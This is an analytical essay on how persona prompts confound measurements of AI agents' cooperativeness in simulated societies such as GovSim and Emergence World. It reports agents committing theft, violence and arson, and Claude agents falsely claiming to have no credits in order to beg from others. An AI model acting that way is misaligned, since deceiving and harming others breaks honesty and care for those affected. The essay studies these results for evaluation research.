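# Persona Prompts and the Reading of AI Agents' Own Cooperative Dispositions

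## Why a named human character clouds what an agent's cooperation shows

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer trains it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers until it replies like a helpful assistant. An agent is a language model run in a loop by other software, which gives the model a description of the situation, reads an action from its reply, carries out the action and returns the result. The description begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions for the whole run. These often include a persona prompt, which sets out who the agent is and may cover its name, occupation, traits, history and whether it is human or AI. A persona prompt can be a page of biography or just a role label, a title such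 as "fisherman" or "Industrialist" with nothing about character or motives.

Researchers put groups of AI agents into simulated societies to see whether they cooperate, usually in a social dilemma, where each party gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. The motive is partly practical. If companies let agents share out bandwidth or water, it matters whether a given model has a cooperative disposition, meaning a tendency to accept a loss for a joint benefit that is stable over a stated range of situations. But experimenters usually tell each agent to play a named human character. When an agent playing a fisherman leaves fish in the lake, the restraint may come from the model's own tendency, its picture of how a fisherman acts, or some mixture, and the catch figures look the same in each case.

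### The fishery in GovSim

A much-used example is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately names a catch, the software removes the fish and publishes who took what, and the agents talk it over. The remaining fish then double, up to the cap. With h tons in the lake and a total catch of X, next month's stock is

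min(100, 2(h − X)).

A full lake recovers completely as long as 50 tons stay in it, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each. A run lasts up to twelve months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons.

This is a dilemma because an agent that overfishes keeps all of its extra catch, while all five share the resulting loss. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. They catch 60 tons in total, and the 40 left double to 80. To get back to 100, the group must again leave 50, so it can catch only 30 tons in the second month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16 instead of 20. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each has caught only 20 tons, compared with 120 each over a year of taking 10 a month.

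(Restraint here is not pure generosity. As Piatti and colleagues point out, even a wholly selfish agent that cares about its long-run reward has to hold back. A lake that survives may therefore reflect foresight as much as any willingness to bear a cost for others.)

The prompt opens "You are John, a fisherman" and places John on a lake with four other fishermen, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. A ton of fish earns a thousand dollars, and each fisherman's goal is to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". These two or three sentences cast the model as a human, though the word "human" never appears. The human setting continues throughout the run. A mayor reads out the monthly catch, the fishermen chat in a restaurant, and one sample memory in the published prompts begins "As John, I need to remember". *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that all five agents have symmetric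 roles and identical rights to the resource, so all five characters in a standard run are of the same kind.

Piatti and colleagues nevertheless describe what they built as a society of AI agents and draw conclusions about AI safety from it. They designed the instructions to avoid nudging the models toward either cooperation or greed, and they gave the fisherman, John, no personality. The word "fisherman" still carries associations for a model trained on a large share of what people have written about fishermen.

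### What the experiment measures and what it leaves out

Some notation helps here. Let C(m, p) be the cooperation rate of model m under persona p in one fixed situation, and C(m, 0) the rate when the experimenter assigns no persona. C(m, 0) describes the model's default behavior, what it does after post-training when nobody has told it who to be. The persona effect is the difference

C(m, p) − C(m, 0).

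GovSim only approximates C(m, fisherman). Its headline measure, the survival rate, is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months, which depends on all five agents together and on sound arithmetic as well as restraint. Suppose a model scores 100%. Its default rate could be 100% with no persona effect, or 20% with a persona effect of 80 points that comes from the many accounts in its training text of fishing villages that look after their stock. Without C(m, 0), the default rate, the score is consistent with either case.

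The persona is a confound, a factor that varies together with the one under study, so the result cannot be attributed to either alone. Comparing several models under the same persona helps only partly, because the persona may raise cooperation in one model and lower it in another, an effect statisticians call an interaction between model and persona.

### Fisherman, shepherd, factory owner

GovSim's results show how much this may matter. Piatti and colleagues wrote two more stories around the same equations. In one, John is a shepherd who decides how many flocks to bring to a common pasture with 100 hectares of grass. In the other, he owns a factory on a river, and every pallet of widgets he makes pollutes 1% of the water. Grass and clean water double each month, as the fish do. The table gives the survival rates, in percent, for every model that sustained any of the three resources for a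 full year. Each rate comes from five runs, so a single run changes it by 20 points.

| Model | Fisherman (lake) | Shepherd (pasture) | Factory owner (river) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are not a guide to current systems, but the pattern still matters. GPT-4-turbo sustained the lake in all five runs and lost the pasture in all five. Even with so few runs, a split that consistent is hard to attribute to chance. An evaluator who had seen only one of the two scenarios would have called the model either a reliable cooperator or hopeless, depending on which one it was.

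Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake may be easier to think about, because a fisherman has to track only fish, whereas the shepherd has grass and sheep and the factory owner has widgets and pollution. This may well be part of the explanation. But the pasture and the river both have two variables, and Claude-3 Opus did slightly better with the pasture than with the lake (by only one run), then let the river collapse in the first month of every run.

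Separate tests of the models' skills in each story, with 150 problems per test, gave mixed evidence on whether difficulty explains the results. GPT-4o correctly worked out the largest amount each person can take without shrinking the stock 100% of the time for fish (the lake), 93% for sheep and 73% for widgets (the river). Asked how much it would take, with no group discussion, it chose a sustainable amount in 53%, 27% and 9% of cases. From lake to river, its choices worsened much more than its arithmetic, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Claude-3 Opus solved the same threshold problem for the river 99% of the time and still ruined the river at once. However, Opus correctly predicted the river's state next month in only 11% of problems, against 50% for the lake, so difficulty may still be part of the explanation.

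Another experiment gave the agents the threshold in a sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. (Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody does that?") Llama-3-70B, which had failed in all three stories, now sustained both the lake and the river in every run. So its earlier failures there look more like a failure to think of the calculation than like greed, whether the model's or John's. But it still destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run. The cause may be something about shepherds, or the warning sentence itself, which in the pasture version has a muddled clause about "consuming 10 hectares of grass".

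The stories differ in other ways too. The fisherman gets paid for his catch, while the shepherd saves money on feed. The fishery story is based on research on communities that developed norms against overfishing, and the pasture story on Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", in which the herders ruin the land. A model trained on both literatures might be continuing each story toward its familiar ending. That explanation fits GPT-4-turbo's behavior well but doesn't fit Claude-3 Opus's at all.

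So the move from lake to pasture changes John's occupation, the story, the wording and perhaps the difficulty at once. To isolate the effect of occupation, an experimenter would have to test each occupation in each place, including a factory owner who fishes on the lake and a shepherd beside the river, and also test an agent with no occupation in each place. Three occupations and three places make nine combinations, not counting the cases without a persona, and GovSim has three of the nine. Its tables show that agents can behave differently in mathematically equivalent scenarios, but not that the persona caused the difference.

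### What later runs found

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted the full year, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. They left out the pasture and the river for lack of computing time, so the replication covers the fisherman's good results but not the gap between him and the shepherd. Translating the fishery prompt into Japanese changed survival times by a month at most.

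Curvo and colleagues changed the story a great deal, replacing the fishery with five housemates who must take out trash before it makes the house unlivable. They describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent. Of the eleven models they ran in both settings, three survived every run as fishermen, while eight, including GPT-4o-mini, did so as housemates. They point to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and also suspect that the models had picked up the human habit of sharing and rotating chores. The second explanation concerns how the models picture people who live together, rather than a general readiness to cooperate. Another possibility is that some models tend to name large numbers. Such a model would fail as a fisherman, because taking too many fish depletes the lake, but pass as a housemate without any change of attitude, because taking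 out too much trash does no harm.

More recent models are no less sensitive to text that leaves the rules unchanged. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the fishery with GPT-4.1 and three other models and added lines about how John and his fellow fishermen regard one another, expressed as scores from −1 to 1. With three GPT-4.1 agents, switching every relation from hostile to friendly raised a combined sustainability score by about 81 points. Surprisingly, in 11 of 12 comparisons, the score was lower when the prompt said all relations were neutral than when it didn't mention relations. This finding is about relations, not occupations, but it suggests that a bland character may not be a fair stand-in for no character when estimating C(m, 0).

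The score also depends on how the agents are made to reason, not only on who they are supposed to be. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without communication and changed how the agents had to reason. The total gain rose from 207 when each agent predicted what the others would do to 400 when each worked out a division of labor from the shared scene and its own role. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later public-goods and coordination experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

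### Two questions for one run

An experimenter can use the same GovSim run to study what people would do in the simulated situation or what the model itself will do when it has a share in a common resource. Piatti and colleagues are interested in both. They want AI systems that cooperate safely, and they also see language models as a way to test theories of human psychology and economic behavior.

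The persona is necessary when agents are used to study how people behave. An agent that ignored being a fisherman would simulate one poorly, and if real shepherds in John's position would overgraze, a simulation that ends in a ruined pasture is accurate. The same result is harder to interpret when the question is how the model itself behaves, because a model that imitates selfish people well could still manage a shared pasture responsibly when acting as itself. The ruined pasture is a warning about the model if it would also overgraze without the persona. Otherwise, it is an artifact of the role.

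Later papers mostly take GovSim in the second sense. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) treats it as a benchmark of models' capacity to cooperate and distinguishes it from Concordia, a software library for open-ended role-play. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim with rules that the agents write for themselves, and describes the agents' readiness to sacrifice themselves and their peers as a "disposition" that experimenters can steer. *Social Priors* (2026), which studies how descriptions of AI users shape the way language models trust and cooperate, uses the five-agent fishery to compare models after different further training, under one condition labeled prosocial and another labeled antisocial.

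In one experiment in the original work, four GPT-4o agents began as locals who care about their village. A fifth joined later under a prompt that made it a newcomer who wants money, will break rules and does not care whether any fish remain. Survival across the three stories fell from 53% to 33%. The newcomer's large catches don't show that GPT-4o is greedy, because the greed was in the instructions. But in one run the newcomer took a great deal at first and then, after talking with the others, cut its catch to a sustainable level, which nothing in its persona called for. That change could reflect GPT-4o's own inclination or its portrayal of how a brash outsider gives way to his neighbors.

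## The view that differences under the same persona belong to the model

One way around this ambiguity is to have two models play the same character in the same world with the same rules. If one model's agents share their money and the other's steal, the character can't account for the difference, since both groups played it. The difference must come from the model, because nothing else in the setup changed.

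In the notation above, the comparison is C(A, p) − C(B, p) for models A and B under one persona p. The evaluator doesn't need to know how a real fisherman behaves, because both models are given the same fisherman persona. The comparison works like an ordinary controlled experiment, and it suits a company choosing between two models for the same job. GovSim's survival rates already allow such comparisons, but its agents could cheat only by taking too much.

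### Ten roles, five worlds

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) applied the design to a simulated town. They work at Emergence AI, which develops autonomous agents. Ten agents live among more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. On each turn, the software gives an agent its role, memories, relationships and current needs, and the agent acts by calling one of more than 120 tools. It can search the web, write a blog post, hug, punch or rob a neighbor, or set a building on fire. Many tools work only in certain locations, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote.

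Agents are under pressure to cooperate or cheat because their energy runs down constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them. A proposal that wins 70% of the vote permanently changes the world, for instance by amending the constitution or removing an agent.

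Akkil and colleagues list theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding as prohibited. The five founding articles of the constitution don't name any of these acts. The bans on violence, theft and arson appear beside the actions, in the system prompt or the tool descriptions.

Five copies of the town ran for up to 15 days. In four, a single model drove all ten agents. The fifth was mixed, with three agents each on Grok and Gemini and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini. The table gives the crime totals from Emergence AI's project page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the number of agents alive at the end.

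| World | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

(The total for the mixed world is uncertain. The agent-by-agent breakdown in the paper adds up to 237, perhaps because the two counts define a crime differently.)

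Akkil and colleagues interpret a high count under identical rules as a sign that the tendency to coerce is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". The comparison is most convincing when the same character appears in different worlds. Kade, the risk researcher, had the same role description in the Claude and Grok worlds, but committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world, while violations made up 3.6% of Kade's actions in the Grok world.

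Another example is Flora, the resource strategist, whose role description calls for an economy that punishes inaction. In the Claude world, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the others passed it. In the Grok world, a little over an hour after the first punch, Flora threatened another agent over "stagnant pitches" and then stole its credits. Both versions of Flora pursued the goal in the same prompt, so it's natural to attribute their different methods to the model.

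The crime totals don't give a simple ranking of the models, even for these ten roles. Gemini's world had 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's had 183 in about four, so both averaged around 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's two crimes probably reflect inactivity more than goodwill, since its agents cast no votes and failed to do what they needed to survive.

The Claude agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues had another model flag suspicious statements, then checked the flags against the credit records. They confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits, claiming to have none when it still had some, compared with 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. The 18 cases come from a handful of episodes, because a plea sent to five neighbors counts five times. But begging under false pretenses is a way of living off others' generosity, and the Claude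 agents would not rank first if cooperation were measured by honesty.

### The wording of the personas

GovSim's agents played fishermen, while these agents played AIs. Each system prompt begins "You are an advanced AI agent in Emergence World, an agent civilization" and then gives a name with a version number ("Kade v0.01"), a profession, a paragraph of role description and a list of personality traits. The project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, describes each citizen as having a distinct personality, profession and worldview. Although the agents had homes, could kiss and flirt, and were under threat of death, the prompt didn't cast them as humans.

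The prompt also names the model that powers the agent's "brain". This line had to differ between worlds, so the prompts weren't quite identical. An agent whose prompt mentions Grok might behave the way its training text portrays Grok. The line may have had no effect, but the researchers could easily have checked with an extra run that removed it or named the wrong model.

Several roles push toward conflict. The conflict mediator's role description instructs the agent, named Anchor, to "manufacture productive conflict" and includes "physical confrontations" among the means. The role's title suggests a peacemaker, though, and the repository's summary of it is about honest debate. The intelligence specialist's description includes "take what you can", and the resource strategist's mentions using resources to "destabilize rivals". The system prompt also lists punching and intimidation, along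 with hugs and kisses, as ways to restore an agent's influence, which is one of its four needs. It also states that physical violence is criminal.

The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, to be used only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This prohibits arson with an exception that depends on the agent's character. The word "character" also encourages the model to treat the whole thing as role-play. Akkil and colleagues included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas and see which agents would use them.

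### How much one run of each world can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general course of each world stayed the same. The published figures come from one representative run per world. They make no statistical claims about model rankings, and they ask readers to take their observations as illustrations and not as causal claims about the models. That is hard to square with their interpretation of a high crime count. They also note that they used cheaper models, not each company's flagship, and that the ten roles never varied. (The Grok agents ran on a variant labeled "non-reasoning", so "the model" here includes its settings.)

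Press coverage still compared the results by model. Fortune (2026) described the Claude simulation as the most socially stable, which is true of that simulation, but readers could easily take it as a verdict on Claude. Outside experts were more careful. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, warned against overinterpreting single runs and said that researchers need to be able to reproduce, perturb and explain such results. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University noted that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes. She considers Emergence World a way to stress-test possibilities, not a forecast.

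Repeated runs matter here because ten agents in one town aren't independent observations. In the Grok world, the intelligence specialist punched Anchor, Anchor punched back at once, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. A small difference in how readily a model retaliates can grow into a large difference in the totals. Replacing the model also replaces all of an agent's neighbors, so the gap between 0 and 683 crimes doesn't measure how differently one Claude agent and one Gemini agent would act in the same situation.

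In principle, the mixed world could separate an agent's own behavior from its neighbors' influence. Violations made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok world but only 0.4% in the mixed one, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to more law-abiding neighbors. But the first figure covers all ten roles, and Grok played only three of them in the mixed world. Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, two of the most combative roles, so the drop in Grok's violations may be partly due to the change in roles.

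The same problem affects the most quoted contrast within the mixed world. Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes in the breakdown, while the two Claude agents committed three between them. One of the Claude agents was the community anchor, a role whose description makes the agent the city's "memory and conscience". Since each role in that world belonged to a single model, the counts can't show which of the two mattered. (The role description doesn't settle the matter either. Anchor ran on Gemini too and committed only three crimes, despite the instruction to use physical confrontations.)

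Kade committed all three of the Claude agents' offenses. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this world, burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and robbed it twice. Kade had committed no crimes in the Claude world, where it had the same model and role. Three acts out of 4,122 are too few to establish a rate, but the provocation is clear from the log. Even a result for one model in one role may therefore hold only when certain other agents are present.

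According to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), a second season of the experiment was under way in July. The repository lists newer and mostly larger models for it, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new season could show whether the differences between the companies' models persist from one generation to the next. The experimenters would have to change the roles to find out whether the differences persist across personas.

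### When the ranking reverses

Suppose hundreds of runs confirmed every figure in the table. The comparison would still apply only to agents with those roles. To see why, write E(m, p) for the persona effect, so that C(m, p) = C(m, 0) + E(m, p). The difference between two models under the same persona is then

C(A, p) − C(B, p) = [C(A, 0) − C(B, 0)] + [E(A, p) − E(B, p)].

The first bracket is the difference in the models' default behavior. The second is the interaction between model and persona, which is zero only when the persona shifts both models by the same amount. Holding the persona constant removes its influence from the comparison only in that case, and giving both models the same prompt doesn't guarantee it.

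Take two invented models and a persona that describes a hard-nosed trader.

| Model | No persona | Hard-nosed trader | Persona effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| B | 60% | 55% | −5 |

A's cooperation rate is 30 points higher than B's by default but 15 points lower when both are given the trader persona. The ranking reverses because the persona lowers A's rate by 45 points more than B's. An evaluator who tested only the traders would recommend B, and a company that then used B without a persona would get the less cooperative model. A's 40% rate as a trader also doesn't indicate its default rate.

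The comparison shows that A cooperates less than B when both play this trader, and that the difference comes from the models. The constant-persona argument is correct up to this point, but it does not justify concluding that A is the less cooperative model in general.

Testing ten roles instead of one helps if the roles differ in the ways that matter. Emergence World's roles differ in occupation, but most of them reward bold action, and several reward confrontation. The experiment has no world in which the ten agents keep their names and tools but have no professions or traits, and in which the arson tool's description doesn't mention characters. We therefore don't know whether Gemini agents would commit hundreds of crimes or none under those conditions.

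### Readiness to play a part

A's 50-point drop when asked to be a hard-nosed trader could mean that A is very good at following character descriptions. B hardly changes, perhaps because its cooperative habits are firmer, or perhaps because personas of any kind have little effect on it. The trader results can't distinguish these explanations, but a second persona, such as a generous neighbor, could help. If B's rate stayed near 60% with that persona, B would appear to mostly ignore personas. If it rose to 95%, B would appear to accept kind roles but resist harsh ones.

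Some of the violence in Emergence World looks like enthusiastic acting. When Anchor returned the first punch in the Grok world, it shouted "punch the complacency out!", and its role description calls complacency the enemy. An agent so nearly reciting its instructions is weak evidence that Grok has a violent streak of its own. The Claude agents had the same instructions, and their different behavior doesn't show that they ignored their roles, since Flora's tax on inactivity was as faithful to its role as any of the thefts. The models may differ more in what they will do to play a role than in how willing they are to play it.

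Defenders of the view can accept all of this and still reply that readiness to play a harmful part is itself a property of the model, and an important one for safety. Companies routinely give agents roles, some carelessly written, and a malicious user can write a worse one. All four models received the same exception for destructive characters and the same notice that arson was a crime, yet they responded very differently. A theft also harms its victim just as much when the agent is playing a character. Akkil and colleagues make a related argument that safety tests should cover the whole deployed system, including the other agents and the environment, and not just the model.

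The reply is convincing as a point about safety, but it changes what the experiment measures. If a model turns aggressive only when prompted to, a developer could train it to refuse such roles or restrict who can write them. Better prompts would do little for a model that is grasping by default. The reply also depends on the assumption that a model that burns down an imaginary library would do comparable harm outside a story. An evaluator could test this by keeping the roles and replacing the arson tool with one that appears to delete a colleague's files.

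How often agents will play the trader determines which of the two invented models is safer. If a fraction q of agents play the trader, average cooperation is 90 − 50q percent for A and 60 − 5q percent for B, which are equal at q = 2/3. A company that gives the trader persona to fewer than two thirds of its agents gets more cooperation from A, even though A did worse in the only test that used a persona.

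## The view that the agent shows the model's picture of a human

On another reading, John's catch reflects the model's picture of fishermen and reveals nothing about the model's own tendencies. Much of a model's training text is about people, so when a prompt casts the model as John, the model continues the story with what that text suggests such a man would do.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argues that language models, to a limited extent, infer from a passage what sort of person is writing and continue it in keeping with that person's beliefs and goals. This predicts the next word better than averaging over the many writers of the training text, whose beliefs and goals conflict. A goal that appears in the output may therefore belong to the inferred writer rather than to the model as a whole.

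Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) apply a similar idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models*. They add that the model doesn't have to settle on one character. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object at the start, but a model can answer every question without having picked one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. GovSim's two or three sentences about John fit a careful fisherman as well as a reckless one, so separate runs may produce different Johns.

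Social scientists have tried to use this ability. Horton (2023), in *Large language models as simulated economic agents*, gave versions of GPT-3 classic choices about dividing money. According to a summary by Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, the most advanced version always chose the largest total payoff when it had no persona. When told to care about fairness, the total or only itself, it chose accordingly. To reproduce real people's choices, the simulation needed a mix of 52% selfish agents, 32% that cared about the total and 15% that cared about equality. The human-like results came from the assigned personas rather than the model's default behavior.

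In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) gave 25 characters a paragraph of biography each and had them live together in a small simulated town. Human raters judged how believable the characters' interview answers were, which is an easier standard to meet than accuracy. The characters were also too agreeable. Isabella, who was planning a Valentine's Day party, rarely turned down other characters' ideas for it, even ones that didn't suit her. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's post-training caused this, so some of the behavior may have come from the model rather than the assigned character.

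If the role-play account is right, an agent's behavior should change with its persona and resemble that of the people the persona describes. Researchers can check the resemblance against experiments on human subjects.

### Human identities and human generosity

Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, made such a check with the dictator game. One player receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to another, who has no say. (Giving here is generosity more than cooperation, since the pair as a whole gains nothing when money changes hands.)

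Ten models from 2024 (GPT-4o and nine open models) each played 10,000 games. Each game used a new, randomly generated person, with an age, gender, education, income, marital status, race and occupation drawn from the categories of two large US surveys, plus one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The recipient could be a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the giver would meet afterwards. The stake ranged from $10 to $100, and in some games the giver could also take money from the recipient.

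In earlier experiments, about 36% of human players gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything, with the rest spread over the amounts between. Most of the models almost always gave either nothing or half, even though they were playing the roles of thousands of different people.

Ma then checked which details changed a model's giving, and whether they changed it in the same direction as in human studies. Eight details about the person and four about the situation are expected to change human giving in a particular direction. The table shows the number of matches for six of the models, using Ma's scores. Ma analyzed only valid games, those in which the model worked out the payoffs correctly.

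| Model | Valid games | Matches on the person (of 8) | Matches on the situation (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,997 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,442 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9,633 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,020 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 9,561 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 535 | 0 | 1 |

Ma concludes that merely assigning a model a human identity doesn't produce human-like behavior. That seems right for the amounts the models gave, but the models differ more than the conclusion suggests. The largest Llama model's giving varied with education, gender, marital status and all four personality dimensions in the same direction as people's giving does.

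GPT-4o is a harder case for the role-play account. None of the eight personal details had a detectable effect in more than 9,500 games, although GPT-4o did change its giving when the players would meet afterwards and when it could take money. It responded to the situation but not, as far as Ma could measure, to who it was supposed to be. Here even the prediction that behavior follows the persona fails. Ma suggests that training to remove demographic bias may be responsible. (The zero for Qwen 2.5 7B means much less, because an analysis of 535 games could easily miss a real effect.)

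The scores cover direction only, so a model could match people on all twelve details and still give twice as much as they do. Because every game had a persona, the study can't show whether the human identities moved the models closer to people or further away.

### Exaggerated characters

A description of how selfish someone is gives a much stronger hint about their generosity than their age or marital status, which are only weak hints. It also had a much stronger effect on the 17 open models that *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) tested with the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. The proposer had €40 and could offer an even split or keep €32 and offer €8.

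Each persona included a level from 1 to 5 of the "dark factor" of personality, a psychological measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. Level 1 described someone who rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain, while level 5 described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and may enjoy others' suffering. Ferraz and colleagues compared the models' decisions with those of 4,166 people whose levels came from a questionnaire.

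From the lowest level to the highest, the share of proposers who offered the even split fell from 91% to 17% among the models and from 90% to 34% among people. The models reproduced the direction of the effect but exaggerated its size. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which Ferraz and colleagues tested in a smaller experiment, exaggerated it more. They always offered the even split at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5, even though the level 3 description is of someone who balances their own interests with those of others. These responses look more like two stereotypes than a varied population. Some of the exaggeration may come from the descriptions, since a person can score high on the questionnaire without being ruthless or enjoying anyone's suffering.

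Responders, who had to accept or reject the €8, behaved differently. The models' acceptance rate rose from 69% at level 1 to 92% at level 3, then fell to 75% at level 5. This is hard to compare with human behavior because the article contradicts itself about the human data. According to its introduction, people with darker personalities accept unfair offers more often, but its results show them accepting far less often. Either way, the change among people was much larger.

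The models' explanations changed more consistently than their acceptance rates. The share of explanations that mentioned fairness fell from 89% at level 1 to 9% at level 5, while the share that mentioned gain rose from 30% to 73%. The trends were similar in both roles. Ferraz and colleagues take this to mean that the models adopt a character's language without the motives behind it.

Another possible explanation is that a model faithfully playing a kind responder and a ruthless one would give different reasons for the same choice. The kind responder might accept €8 to avoid hurting the proposer, while the ruthless one might accept because €8 is better than nothing. Ferraz and colleagues also tried personas that spelled out how the character reacts to unfair offers. With these personas, acceptance tended to rise with the dark-factor level in the five models they tested. This fits the idea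 that the models follow the character once the prompt makes clear what the character would do, although such a prompt comes close to dictating the choice.

The experiment also measured the interaction between model and persona. Among proposers, the persona's level accounted for 37% of the variation in choices, the model for 23%, and the interaction for 22%. Among responders, the figures were 4%, 42% and 26%. If all the models acted on one shared stereotype of selfish people, the interaction would be close to zero. The models seem to differ either in how they picture such people or in how readily they act on that picture. This makes it harder to compare two models under the same persona, because a difference due to the models may still be a difference in how they picture people.

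### Human-like cooperation without a human part

Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that one model still resembled people without a persona, which is evidence against the view that agents resemble people only because they are playing them. They gave three small open models the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and had them play 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played in 2014.

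In each game, the players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T points and the cooperator earns S, where T ranges from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. Only 25 of the 121 games, those with T above 10 and S below 5, are social dilemmas. In many of the others, even a selfish player would cooperate.

The table compares the models with the festival visitors. It also includes the Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic prediction for players who each choose the best response to the other. The typical gap is the square root of the mean squared difference between the two cooperation rates in each game.

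| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 |

Llama came closest to people's choices, closer than game theory did, but a gap of 18 points in a typical game is still large. The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because even the Nash equilibrium, which is calculated without any picture of how people behave, correlates with their choices at 0.78. Any player that cooperates more when the payoffs favor it will resemble people to some extent.

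Llama's result also took a lot of tuning. When the researchers asked only for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human-like pattern became clear only after they led it through the possible outcomes step by step and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic. They chose the wording of these prompts based on how much cooperation it produced in games where cooperating is the only sensible choice. They didn't fit the prompts directly to the human data, but people also cooperate most in those games.

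The match is also with an average across many players. The original experiment sorted its players into types, including 30% who tried to stay ahead of the other player and 17% who always cooperated. Llama started every game afresh, so there were no individual players to sort. Horton's varied personas at least represented different kinds of people, which a single unvarying assistant can't do.

Even with these reservations, the results show that resembling people is a poor test of whether an agent is playing a person. Ma's models had human identities but often didn't give like humans. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Ma's study, cooperated in a roughly human pattern without any human identity. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tentatively suggest that training has made Llama imitate human behavior. If they are right, a model can imitate people in general without playing anyone in particular, unless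 the helpful assistant is itself a character.

### When the picture is wrong

An agent that doesn't resemble people may still be playing a human rather than acting as itself, just as an actor who knows little about fishing may play a fisherman badly. Ma cites Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), who asked GPT-4o to predict human choices in dictator games. It consistently predicted that people would be more altruistic and less self-interested than they are. An agent that acted on this prediction would give more than people do, even though it was doing what it predicted a human would do.

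The persona can also make the predictions less accurate. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles from people's conduct in earlier experiments and used them to simulate new participants under new rules. A profile with a single well-chosen trait predicted the human results better than no profile or a general-purpose persona did, and adding more traits brought no clear benefit. Several other traits and some profiles built from a different type of game made the predictions worse than having no profile. A model could therefore have a good picture of people and still mispredict their behavior because the persona emphasizes the wrong details. Ma's combination of demographics and personality types may have had this problem.

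These explanations make the role-play account hard to test. If human-like behavior counts as good acting and all other behavior as bad acting, no comparison with people could count against the account. Even the finding that personas made no difference to GPT-4o's behavior in Ma's games would fit, if the model represents people of every age and personality as equally generous. To test the account, an experimenter has to measure the model's picture of a human separately from its behavior in the role.

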